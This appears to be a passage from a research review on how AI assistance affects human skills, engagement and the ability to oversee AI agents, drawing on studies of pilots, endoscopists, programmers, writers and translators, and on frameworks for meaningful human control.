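People may get better at overseeing agents with experience. They learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, and they may learn the same about agents, so early failures may not be a good guide to how experienced users will do. There are already signs of adaptation. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites work by Huang and colleagues which suggests that experienced developers control agents by prompting them, approving their plans and validating their work instead of reviewing it line by line.

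Mitchell and colleagues give three replies. First, a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent acts, and following a multi-step plan as it unfolds is much harder than judging a web page. Second, people already report that their attention and abilities are suffering, and a study of electrical activity in the brain found weaker connectivity in people who used a language model. Third, agents are improving faster than people can adapt to them.

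Agents do differ from search engines, but a lot of their work doesn't need live supervision. A developer can review a finished pull request at any speed and ask for a smaller one. The brain recordings came from people writing essays, and weaker connectivity may mean only that they were making less effort at the time. The objection is about whether people would adapt over a year or two, and neither those recordings nor reports of tiredness show whether they would.

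In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants with more experience of agents were no better at fixing silent faults, which suggests that practice with agents isn't enough to teach people to oversee them. Participants did improve after they saw which of their solutions had failed. People learned how far to trust search engines partly because a bad result is often obvious within seconds. But someone who approves a silent fault may not hear about it for months, if ever, and will meanwhile count the work as a success.

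Rapid improvement in agents could help or hinder adaptation. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues relied on a sense of what the agent usually got right and wrong, and that sense may be out of date when a new model arrives. A better model makes fewer mistakes, so an overseer who misses the same share of them lets fewer through. But the overseer has fewer mistakes to learn from, which is why Bainbridge thought operators of the most reliable plants would need the most training.

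## Skills that fade and skills that never form

Someone has to decide which skills overseers still need before anyone can train them. Workers who use AI can lack a skill for three reasons. An expert may lose it through lack of practice, like a developer who hasn't tracked down a memory leak in two years. A newcomer may never acquire it, because the AI did the work people usually learn it from. Or the skill may have become obsolete, even for the people who check the AI's work.

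People use the word deskilling for all of these, but losing an obsolete skill doesn't weaken oversight. An overseer needs the skills to notice a fault, judge a repair or take over the work, and can safely forget the rest. Shen and Tamkin (2026) reasoned similarly when they designed a quiz for programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They left out questions that required writing code, because a programmer can correct a syntax error with a quick search, and kept questions about reading code, finding faults and understanding concepts.

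A skill is obsolete only if the machine is reliable enough that nobody has to check that part of its work, as with compilers and memory management. A doctor who always works with an AI that marks suspicious growths still needs to be able to find them unaided, because the AI sometimes misses one.

Poor performance without AI doesn't prove that a worker has lost a skill. People used to AI help may still have the skill but pay less attention or give up sooner. A change of routine might restore their attention within a day, whereas rebuilding a lost skill takes practice.

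### Pilots without their automation

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) found in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* that airline pilots can keep the ability to fly by hand while losing some of the thinking that goes with it. They tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft, and only two practised flying without the autopilot and its on-screen guidance even sometimes. When they flew this way in the simulator, they left the assigned course once in 48 assignments during the arrival and missed the assigned speed by more than 10 knots in seven of 48. On autopilot they had missed the speed in four of 48, a difference that could be due to chance.

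Navigation went much worse. A flight computer normally follows the route and moves on to the next point. In this test, the pilots had to navigate without it, using radio beacons, a method that all of them had learned and none still practised. Fifteen tuned in the beacon correctly and fifteen reached it, so they remembered how to use the equipment. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what to do next. Seven missed, by two nautical miles or more, the point at which a pilot must decide whether to abandon a landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot finished without a significant error.

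The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns pilots of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots took each step.

| | Altimeter lagged | Heading was wrong | Airspeed was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed a problem | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or set off the stall warning | 12 | 6 | 15 |

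Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many didn't compare the faulty instrument with the others in the cockpit. All five pilots who failed to check the other altimeters left their assigned altitude. When the airspeed reading was wrong, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times.

Among the 16 pilots Casner and colleagues studied, those whose thoughts drifted away from the flight more often made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. The researchers think that pilots may keep their navigation skills if they actively follow what the flight computer does, and lose them if they don't. But a correlation in such a small group is weak evidence for this, and pilots who navigate badly may also be less interested in navigation. The researchers had no earlier test results for these pilots, so they inferred the decline from the pilots' reports of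 thorough training. They cite a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer that measured forgetting directly. After four months without flying, participants could still handle the controls, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had got much worse.

If programming skills fade in the same way, a developer who oversees AI-written code could lose the ability to trace a fault through a system but still write a neat function by hand. Finding it easy to write some code might then wrongly convince the developer that no skills had faded. The kind of practice also matters. Pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings in refresher training did no better when the instruments failed than those who had not, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

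### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence that AI erodes expert skill comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen. Hospitals judge doctors partly by how often their examinations find at least one adenoma, because doctors who find more adenomas prevent more cancers.

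Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the examination date determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after its introduction. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies before the study. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

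The researchers didn't randomise the timing, so something other than the use of AI may have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382, including those with AI, in the second. The patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas. Adjusting for age, sex and alarm symptoms hardly changed the result, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

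The results with AI raise a further doubt. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, less than the 28.4% they had found before it arrived. AI usually raises detection in randomised trials. A lower rate even with AI would be expected if the later patients had fewer adenomas, although this difference could be due to chance.

The fall was also uneven. The five female doctors' detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the 14 male doctors' rate from 25.2% to 22.4%. If everyone had kept their earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, and the five women account for about two-thirds of those. Detection fell furthest at the two centres that had the highest rates, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Doctors found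 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before, but these were too rare for the study to detect a modest change.

Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had 28 years of experience on average and still did nearly half their examinations without AI, so they were getting regular practice. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. Effort can change faster than people forget a skill like arithmetic. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a series of randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Participants who had used AI for 10 to 15 minutes on arithmetic or reading comprehension did worse and gave up more often once they lost it than people who had never had it.

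The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence that clinicians get worse at working without AI after using it. A longer study since then, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the effect. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

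| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after the AI period than before it, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. That range excludes the Polish estimate of 31% lower, but not a smaller loss. Doctors might also have become worse at finding very small growths, which the Norwegian measure leaves out. Together, the two studies give little reason to think that a few months of using AI weakens skills built over decades, but they can't show what several years would do.

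### Learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin studied 52 programmers who were learning to use Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. None had used it before. Anthropic calls the participants mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They lacked knowledge of this one tool, so the results also apply to experts who move into an unfamiliar area.

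Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and to write code that retrieved records and handled missing ones. All of them could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the full solution. Participants knew a quiz would follow, but the researchers told them to work as fast as they could. Nobody could use AI in the quiz.

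People who had used the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. Anthropic and much of the coverage describe this 17-percentage-point gap as scoring "17% lower", but 50 is about 25% lower than 67. Shen and Tamkin's paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The loss is substantial by any of these figures and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01).

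The assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. The assistant helped people finish, since four of the 26 programmers without it ran out of time on the second task and none of those with it did.

The gap was largest on questions about finding faults and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin suggest, plausibly, that this is because participants with the assistant ran into fewer errors during the tasks, typically one, compared with three for those without it. Some of those errors came from misusing Trio, for example by starting an operation without waiting for its result, and programmers had to learn how Trio works to fix them. But the researchers hadn't planned to compare question types, and they didn't vary the number of errors people ran into.

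The trial lasted about an hour, and participants took the quiz immediately afterward. They also had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needs it for their job. Shen and Tamkin didn't test coding agents, but they expect them to have a worse effect than their chat assistant because people don't have to think as much about what to ask.

### Six ways of using the assistant

From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted most of the people who had the assistant into six patterns of use.

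| Pattern | What participants did | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Delegation | Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
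| Growing reliance | Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Debugging by AI | Repeatedly had the AI check or fix the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

Weighted by group size, the 12 people in the first three patterns averaged about 69%, slightly above the 67% average of the programmers without the assistant, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. This doesn't show that people who use AI to understand the code lose nothing, because Shen and Tamkin divided the patterns into high-scoring and low-scoring ones after seeing the results. The better half of almost any group will score above the group's average, and the better half of the programmers without the assistant presumably scored well above 67%.

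The groups were also tiny (the highest score in the table comes from two people), and participants chose their own way of working. Those who asked about concepts may already have been better programmers, and those who kept asking the AI to fix their code may have done so because they were lost. Anthropic accepts that the patterns don't show what caused the scores. In the browser-game experiment, asking an agent for explanations made no visible difference.

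The same difficulty affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which people could choose to ask for AI help with logic puzzles. Working alone afterwards, those who had asked for help got 3.42 items right a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. People who find puzzles hard are more likely to ask for help, so the gap may have existed from the start. People also performed better with AI than they did alone, so a manager who judges trainees by their assisted work may think they have learned more than they have.

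Despite these problems, Shen and Tamkin's trial includes one useful comparison. Participants who retyped the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it, although retyping took longer. If people learn from making things, they probably learn from deciding what to write rather than from typing it.

### Workers who kept what they had learned

Some workers do keep what they have learned with AI. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents. An AI assistant suggested replies during online chats, and the agents could use, change or ignore them. With the assistant, agents resolved about 15% more issues an hour on average, and the least experienced gained most. When the assistant occasionally stopped working, agents who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they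 got it.

A randomised experiment, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), also found that using AI did no detectable harm to participants' later performance without it. Participants proposed the root cause of a problem, some of them with AI, and then all answered questions about the task without AI. Among participants with less education, those who had used AI did modestly better on these questions. But the questions were about the task they had just done, so these participants may have remembered the AI's answer without getting better at solving such problems.

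Training with AI may help doctors too. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that trainees who had learned with AI did better on quality measures in later colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally. The comparison was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so differences in individual ability could easily explain the result.

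Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wiles and colleagues on consultants without a technical background, who could do data-science work with AI but not after they lost access to it. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an exoskeleton, which makes its wearer stronger only while they have it on.

### Why the results differ

The support agents still did much of the job themselves. Many times a day, they read a customer's message, decided whether the suggested reply was suitable and soon saw whether it had worked. The AI also gave them examples to learn from. By contrast, a programmer who pastes in a finished solution does the task once and skips the part that teaches the most. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* cites an experiment that supports this explanation. Secondary-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, but a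 version designed to act as a tutor partly prevented the harm.

The researchers also measured different abilities. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how fast agents handled ordinary chats during the outages, while Shen and Tamkin asked programmers to find faults. The pilots' results show that someone can be good at routine work and bad at diagnosis. An agent who has learned to answer common questions quickly may still be unable to tell when the AI's answer to a rare one is wrong, and oversight depends more on catching such errors than on speed.

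Some studies compare people with their earlier selves, and others compare them with people who learned without AI. The difference is important for interpreting the results of the less experienced Norwegian doctors. Their detection rate was no different after the AI period than before it, once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for differences between the doctors. But the study followed them for about two years, and doctors who have done only a few hundred colonoscopies might be expected to improve in that time anyway. The AI may have made no difference, or it may have kept them from improving. The study can't distinguish between the two because it had no group of trainees who worked without AI throughout. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

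The findings are less contradictory than they seem, because a newcomer who learns with AI may become competent at routine work sooner than one who learns without it, yet end up worse at diagnosing faults.

### Studies that last longer than an hour

A loss that appears an hour after using AI might disappear or grow as people gain experience. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested 55 students again after 48 hours. By then, 41% of those who had used AI couldn't recall a single line of their code, compared with 4% of those who hadn't. The difference outlasted the session, but the test measured memory of one program rather than skill.

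*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a ten-week study by Jošt and colleagues in which 32 undergraduates learned React, a tool for building web pages. Students who relied more on AI acquired less skill. This is a correlation, and it could arise because struggling students have more reason to rely on AI.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) compares how successive cohorts practise an elite skill. Newer cohorts practise in ways consistent with AI help, and the difference doesn't come from established users changing their habits. The study doesn't establish that AI caused the difference, but if AI did, the main risk would be newcomers failing to develop skills, rather than experts losing them.

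*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) gives the longest account of experts, following cancer specialists through the first year of an AI system that drafts radiation treatment plans. Planning became 15% faster and staff reported more confidence, but after some months specialists began saying things like "My intuition is rusting." Ehsan and colleagues concluded from interviews, workshops and sessions in which staff thought aloud while they worked that manual skills had atrophied. These methods are better at revealing what specialists felt they were losing than at measuring how much skill they had lost. One specialist admitted, "I approve too quickly", but a person can check carelessly with their skills intact.

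Studies that follow professional developers for months mostly measure output. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) cites a review of 39 studies which suggests that most research on these tools doesn't follow people over time. It also describes randomised field experiments that followed developers for several months, but those measured how many tasks the developers completed. Researchers could learn much more from such an experiment if they also tested how well the developers debug without AI at the start and end.

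## Engagement, ownership and the sense of doing whole work

People usually put more effort into studying work they regard as their own. They reread it, worry about it and want to know why it failed. An overseer may be able to trace a fault but not bother, because the code feels like somebody else's. So if overseeing makes people care less about a product, they may understand it less well even when they have the time and ability to study it.

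Caring about the work can also make it harder to judge. People tend to overvalue things they helped make, which psychologists call the IKEA effect, so a developer who feels that some code is theirs may be slow to admit it's wrong.

### What makes people care about a job

Hackman and Oldham (1976), in *Motivation through the Design of Work*, gave the best-known account of why some jobs motivate people more than others. They described jobs by five characteristics:

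- skill variety, the range of different skills the job calls for;
- task identity, the degree to which the worker completes a whole, identifiable piece of work;
- task significance, the effect of the work on other people;
- autonomy, the worker's freedom to schedule the work and decide how to do it;
- feedback, the information that the work itself gives about how well the worker is doing.

In Hackman and Oldham's model, variety, identity and significance make work feel meaningful. Autonomy makes workers feel responsible for the results, and feedback lets them know what the results are. Someone with all of this can learn that they personally did well at something they care about, which feels good and makes them want to do well again. They doubted that people would get this reward if they felt responsible for meaningful work but never found out how well they were doing it. Overseers are in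 that position when they approve AI-produced work with faults that nobody notices.

Hackman and Oldham combined the ratings, each from 1 to 7, into a motivating potential score:

Motivating potential score = (variety + identity + significance) ÷ 3 × autonomy × feedback

Suppose one developer, the maker, writes the payment feature of an online shop by hand and maintains it after launch. A reviewer spends the day approving changes that AI agents make throughout the shop's code. A director decides what the payment feature should do and how it should work, has an agent write it, and then maintains it as the maker would. The ratings below are invented for illustration.

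| | Maker | Reviewer | Director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Task identity | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Task significance | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Autonomy | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Feedback | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Motivating potential score | 170 | 24 | 133 |
| Sum of the ratings | 28 | 17 | 26 |

The reviewer's score is so low mainly because the job offers little autonomy and feedback. Lowering the maker's task identity alone from 6 to 3 would reduce the score only from 170 to 140, while lowering autonomy alone from 5 to 3 would reduce it to 102. According to the model, reviewers lose more motivation from having little say in the product and hearing little about how it turned out than from not making the whole of it.

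Hackman and Oldham tested the model on 658 employees in 62 jobs and found support for it. Researchers published more than 200 empirical articles about it over the next decade, and a 1987 review by Yitzhak Fried and Gerald Ferris found modest support overall. The five characteristics predict how people feel about their jobs better than how well they perform. Adding the ratings predicts outcomes better than multiplying them, as the formula does. The maker's job scores seven times as high as the reviewer's when the ratings are multiplied, but less than twice as high when they are added.

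People also differ in what they want from work. Hackman and Oldham cite a 1965 study by Turner and Lawrence in which workers in small-town factories were more satisfied in more complex jobs, while city workers were less satisfied in them. Hackman and Oldham attributed such differences to how much people want to grow at work, although many later studies found that this desire makes little difference. Their model, like Blauner's thesis about automated plants, concerns how work feels rather than what workers know about the product.

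### Essays people could not quote

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on whether AI-assisted work feels like one's own. Fifty-four people from universities around Boston wrote a 20-minute essay in each of three sessions, on questions such as whether true loyalty requires unconditional support. A third could use only ChatGPT, a third could use a search engine without AI answers, and a third had no tools. After each session, the researchers asked participants to quote a sentence from their essay and to say how much of the essay was theirs. The table shows how many of the 18 people in each group quoted a sentence correctly and how many claimed full ownership.

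| | ChatGPT | Search engine | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct quotation, session 1 | 0 | 15 | 16 |
| Correct quotation, session 2 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Correct quotation, session 3 | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Full ownership, session 1 | 9 | 6 | 16 |
| Full ownership, session 2 | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| Full ownership, session 3 | 12 | 17 | 18 |

The question about quotations surprised participants in the first session, and nobody in the ChatGPT group could answer it. By the second session they expected it and most could answer it, much as a warning helped in the offloading experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues. But someone who expects the question can memorise one sentence for the interview without understanding the argument.

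Participants' sense of ownership doesn't explain who remembered what they had written. After the first session, fewer search users than ChatGPT users claimed full ownership of their writing, yet nearly all the search users could quote from it. They had presumably composed most of their own sentences, as had the people without tools, so their recall looks more like the generation effect, in which people better remember what they produce themselves, than a result of feeling that the writing was theirs.

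Half of the ChatGPT users claimed full ownership even in the first session, while three claimed none. They had used it for different tasks. One said it had "helped with grammar checking, but everything else came from the brain", and others used it to translate or to suggest a structure. A group average therefore combines very different users, some who made the argument themselves and some who left it to ChatGPT.

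Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which the nine who had used ChatGPT wrote without tools and the nine who had written without tools used ChatGPT. Seven people in one group quoted correctly and only one in the other did, but Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, found that the original paper contradicts itself about which group did better. The session therefore can't show whether ChatGPT had a lasting effect on recall. All nine people who had worked without tools recognised all three of their earlier topics, compared with three of the nine who had used ChatGPT, though these groups are small.

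Kosmyna and colleagues also recorded electrical activity at 32 points on the scalp and estimated how strongly the signals at different points were connected. They reported the weakest connections in the ChatGPT group. Stanković and colleagues make several objections:

- The researchers counted connections that were stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer of them didn't necessarily have less brain activity.
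- They may have run up to 1,000 statistical tests without making clear how they corrected for so many.
- In some frequency bands, the ChatGPT group had stronger connections than the search group.
- Weaker connections can also reflect a change of strategy.

Stanković and colleagues calculate that a reliable comparison would have needed about 159 people. That figure assumes a medium-sized effect, so the small sample is mainly a problem for the brain measurements and the fourth session. The gap in quoting in the first session, 0 of 18 against 16 of 18, is far too large to be due to chance. But the critics doubt that quoting a sentence shows much about learning. Kosmyna and colleagues asked participants to summarise their main arguments, which would have been a better test, but according to the critics never reported the answers.

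Brain recordings of programmers are also inconclusive so far. *The Vibe Paradox* (2026) recorded people while they programmed with AI, using a gel-free headset, which gives noisier signals. One combination of AI and project had recordings from only three people, so the researchers described the brain data without testing for differences.

Questionnaires also suggest lower engagement. In *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers* (2025), which had only 40 participants, people who had used ChatGPT averaged 2.95 out of 5 on a scale of mental engagement, and people who hadn't averaged 4.19. Scores varied far more among the ChatGPT users (a standard deviation of 1.18, compared with 0.45), so some of them were probably as engaged as the people who worked without it.

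### Going back to work without AI

Using AI on one task may change how people feel about the next. *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025) describes four experiments by Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues in which 3,500 participants did office tasks such as writing an email or a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task but not the second, while others did both without AI. Those who went from using ChatGPT to working alone reported an 11% decline in intrinsic motivation (interest in the work for its own sake) and a 20% increase in boredom.

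Wu and colleagues think people felt less connected to work they weren't fully in charge of. That may be right, but ordinary writing may also just seem slow after a few minutes with ChatGPT. The tasks were short, and a dip in interest an hour into an experiment could fade within a day or grow over months.

The result matters for overseers because they often have to switch from AI-assisted to independent work. A developer who approves an agent's changes all morning may have to trace a fault by hand in the afternoon, and boredom would do the most harm then. Wu and colleagues recommend, among other things, that employers rotate people between AI-assisted and independent tasks. Rotation may keep skills in practice, but it also repeats the switch after which their participants were bored.

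### Translators who became correctors

Translators moved from producing work to correcting a machine's work years before programmers did. In post-editing, a translator corrects a machine translation. In a controlled experiment in 2013, Spence Green, Jeffrey Heer and Christopher Manning compared post-editing with unaided translation by professionals working from English into Arabic, French or German. Post-editing was faster and produced better translations.

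Work can get faster without getting easier. In 2018 Antonio Toral, Martijn Wieling and Andy Way had six professional literary translators put a chapter of the novel *Warm Bodies* into Catalan, partly from scratch and partly by correcting machine translations. When correcting output from the better of two machine systems, the translators produced 36% more per hour and typed 23% less than when working from scratch. They paused 42% less often, but their pauses were 25% longer. Longer pauses usually indicate harder thinking, so the decisions left to the translators may have been the difficult ones, as Bainbridge found with the tasks automation leaves to plant operators.

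In a companion study led by Joss Moorkens, all six translators preferred to work from scratch. Their main reason was creative freedom, which they felt they lost when working one segment at a time. The less experienced translators did find the machine's suggestions useful. Six people are too few to represent the profession, and literary translators probably value freedom more than people who translate instruction manuals.

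The complaint about segments matters for understanding the whole, because translation software typically shows the translator one sentence at a time. In a 2018 study by Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk, professional translators compared human and machine translations, and they preferred the human version more strongly when they saw whole documents than when they saw single sentences. A translator working sentence by sentence can miss that two sentences, each fine by itself, use different words for the same contract. A developer who reviews an agent's work file by file can miss faults between files in the same way.

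Post-editors also tend to stay close to the machine's output. When Guerberof-Arenas and Toral compared translations of a Kurt Vonnegut story in 2022, reviewers rated the unaided versions most creative, the post-edited ones next and the raw machine output last. The researchers concluded that starting from machine output constrained the translators. These studies measured speed, preference and quality but not what translators could explain about a text afterwards, so they support only part of the worry about overseers.

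Translators also have a financial reason to do less. Agencies commonly pay less per word for post-editing because it should take less time. If a translator produces 36% more words an hour, a rate below about 74% of the full one cuts hourly income. The translator can then make up the loss only by working faster, and skipping a reread of the whole text is an easy way to do that. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 43% of the translators who replied said that generative AI had reduced the value of their income, though people who have lost income may be more likely to reply.

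### Experts with too much to review

Hackman and Oldham worried mainly about dull jobs. They noted in 1976 that researchers had paid little attention to overstimulating ones, perhaps because few ordinary workers had them. *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, by Tate and Yang of Victoria University of Wellington, describes experts in New Zealand whose work reviewing AI output is now overstimulating. The paper draws on a panel discussion and conversations with organisations.

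Tate and Yang describe how somebody with little knowledge of a subject uses AI to produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes. An expert then spends hours correcting and rewriting it, and takes responsibility for the result. The creator of a document used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and they say the shares have now more than reversed. Some reviewers "let it go" because they can't keep up. In the organisations Tate and Yang spoke with, experts facing unrealistic expectations suffered burnout, low job satisfaction and high turnover.

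The shares can reverse without reviewers doing more work. If a report used to take eight hours to write and two to review, and AI cuts the writing to half an hour, the reviewer's share of the time rises from 20% to 80% even though the review still takes two hours. Reviewers become overloaded when creators use the time they save to produce more reports. A person who writes a report every half hour can produce 16 in an eight-hour day, which would take one reviewer 32 hours.

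This is a commentary, so it can't show how common burnout is or whether AI caused it. But it fits what Ranganathan and Ye heard from workers who felt busier and more stretched. It also points to a gap in the job characteristics model, which has no term for having too much work. An expert who signs off important reports has plenty of significance and responsibility, but may have far too many reports to review.

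### People who would rather direct

Some people prefer directing work to doing it. In Anthropic's study of its own staff, some engineers said they cared more about what their code achieved than about writing it. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* links working with AI to higher employee engagement, partly because employees found the work more meaningful and felt more capable of creative work.

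People seem to be more engaged in work with AI when they decide more of it themselves. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites research in which employees found work more satisfying and meaningful when they worked directly with an AI, took part in decisions and remained accountable. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, AI is more likely to motivate people who can choose how they use it, while people in rigid workflows may merely comply.

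*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026) tested this with random assignment. In the study, 285 students each wrote a 1,000-word story alone one day and another with ChatGPT the next, in one of three ways. "Confirmation" writers let the AI supply the idea, outline, draft and edits, and could only accept or reject them. "Creativity" writers came up with the idea and outline and left the drafting and editing to the AI. "Copilot" writers worked with the AI throughout.

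All three groups took about the same time, but the confirmation writers were less satisfied than the others. One felt "super removed from the content of the story". The group's essays about the experience also expressed less pride, although that difference narrowly misses significance after correcting for the ten themes the researchers compared. The quality of their stories changed less favourably from the first day to the second than that of the copilot writers' stories. They did not complain noticeably more about losing authorship.

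The creativity writers wrote almost none of the prose but were about as satisfied as the copilot writers. They resemble a developer who designs a feature and has an agent build it. One said that shaping the story from the start kept it "aligned with my vision", though another complained that the AI's draft "just didn't have my voice". So people may feel that a product is theirs without making every part of it, if they decide what it will be.

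The researchers deliberately made the confirmation condition extreme by telling those writers not to offer any ideas, and few developers oversee agents under such a rule. The writers were students who used an old model, ChatGPT 3.5, for less than two hours. Writing a story also offers more room for self-expression than fixing an invoice system.

Still, workers can drift into something like the confirmation condition without being told to. In *Stack Underflow*, Malouf (2026), a software engineer at a large technology company, describes pasting colleagues' technical questions into an agent and rewording the answers, and calls much of the job "that of a stenographer and a puppet". On a simple coding test, Malouf could still explain the solution but gave up on writing it. This is one person's essay, but it describes an engineer who nominally directs an agent and has handed over much of the thinking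 as well as the writing of code.

People can also prefer directing an AI even when they learn less about what it makes, as students did in the browser-game experiment. Hosanagar and Ahn didn't test how well the satisfied writers knew their own stories.

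## How much understanding meaningful control requires

A developer can feel that a product is theirs and still be unable to control it. Suppose an agent proposes a new way for an online shop to retry failed payments, and the developer can accept or reject it. If the developer can't tell whether the change will charge some customers twice, the power to reject it gives them little control. Rejecting every change would prevent the double charges but make the agent useless. A person has meaningful control only with the knowledge, the power and the time to change what a system does. It is hard to say how much knowledge that takes, because nobody can know everything about a large product.

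### What control needs besides a veto

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, combine philosophy, psychology, law and computer science to work out when oversight succeeds. They take its main purpose to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they have

- causal power, meaning that they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
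- epistemic access, meaning that they know enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk;
- self-control, meaning that they can decide on an action and carry it out;
- fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk.

An overseer whose stop button doesn't work lacks causal power. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles through long, dull shifts may lose the attention that self-control requires, however much they know about vehicles. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could have the power, knowledge and self-control to do the job well, but use them to make admissions less fair.

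Intentions can go wrong in more ordinary ways. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager whose duty to find the best job candidates with AI may conflict with the duty to guard against its unfairness. Developers are often in a similar position because the person overseeing an agent is usually also using it to do their own work, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more satisfying oversight jobs could encourage better intentions, which is one reason engagement matters for control.

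Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also what make a person morally responsible. If so, a company can't fairly blame an overseer for approving a fault that the company gave them no means of understanding.

For epistemic access, overseers need to know only enough to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't say how much that is, because it varies by situation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) makes the condition easier to apply by separating whether the right information is available, whether the overseer notices it and whether they interpret it correctly. In the online shop, a log may record every charge, but a developer may never open it, or may mistake a double charge for two orders.

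How much the overseer must know also depends on the decision they face. Here is roughly what some decisions about the shop's payment queue would require.

| Decision | What the overseer has to know |
|---|---|
| Stop the queue | That something is wrong, and what happens to orders while the queue is off |
| Undo the latest change | That this change caused the trouble, and what will happen to payments made since |
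| Approve a new change | What the change should do, and which other parts rely on the present behaviour |
| Redesign the queue | Why it works as it does, including limits that the code doesn't mention |

Only redesigning a system requires something close to what Naur called the theory of a program. Someone who can stop the system with little disruption can therefore control some risks without understanding much of it. But a shop that stops taking payments soon loses sales.

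Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) grew out of the debate about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. They argue that being "in the loop" isn't enough for control, because a person in the loop may only press a button whenever a light comes on. Even someone whose actions make a real difference may not understand what the system can do.

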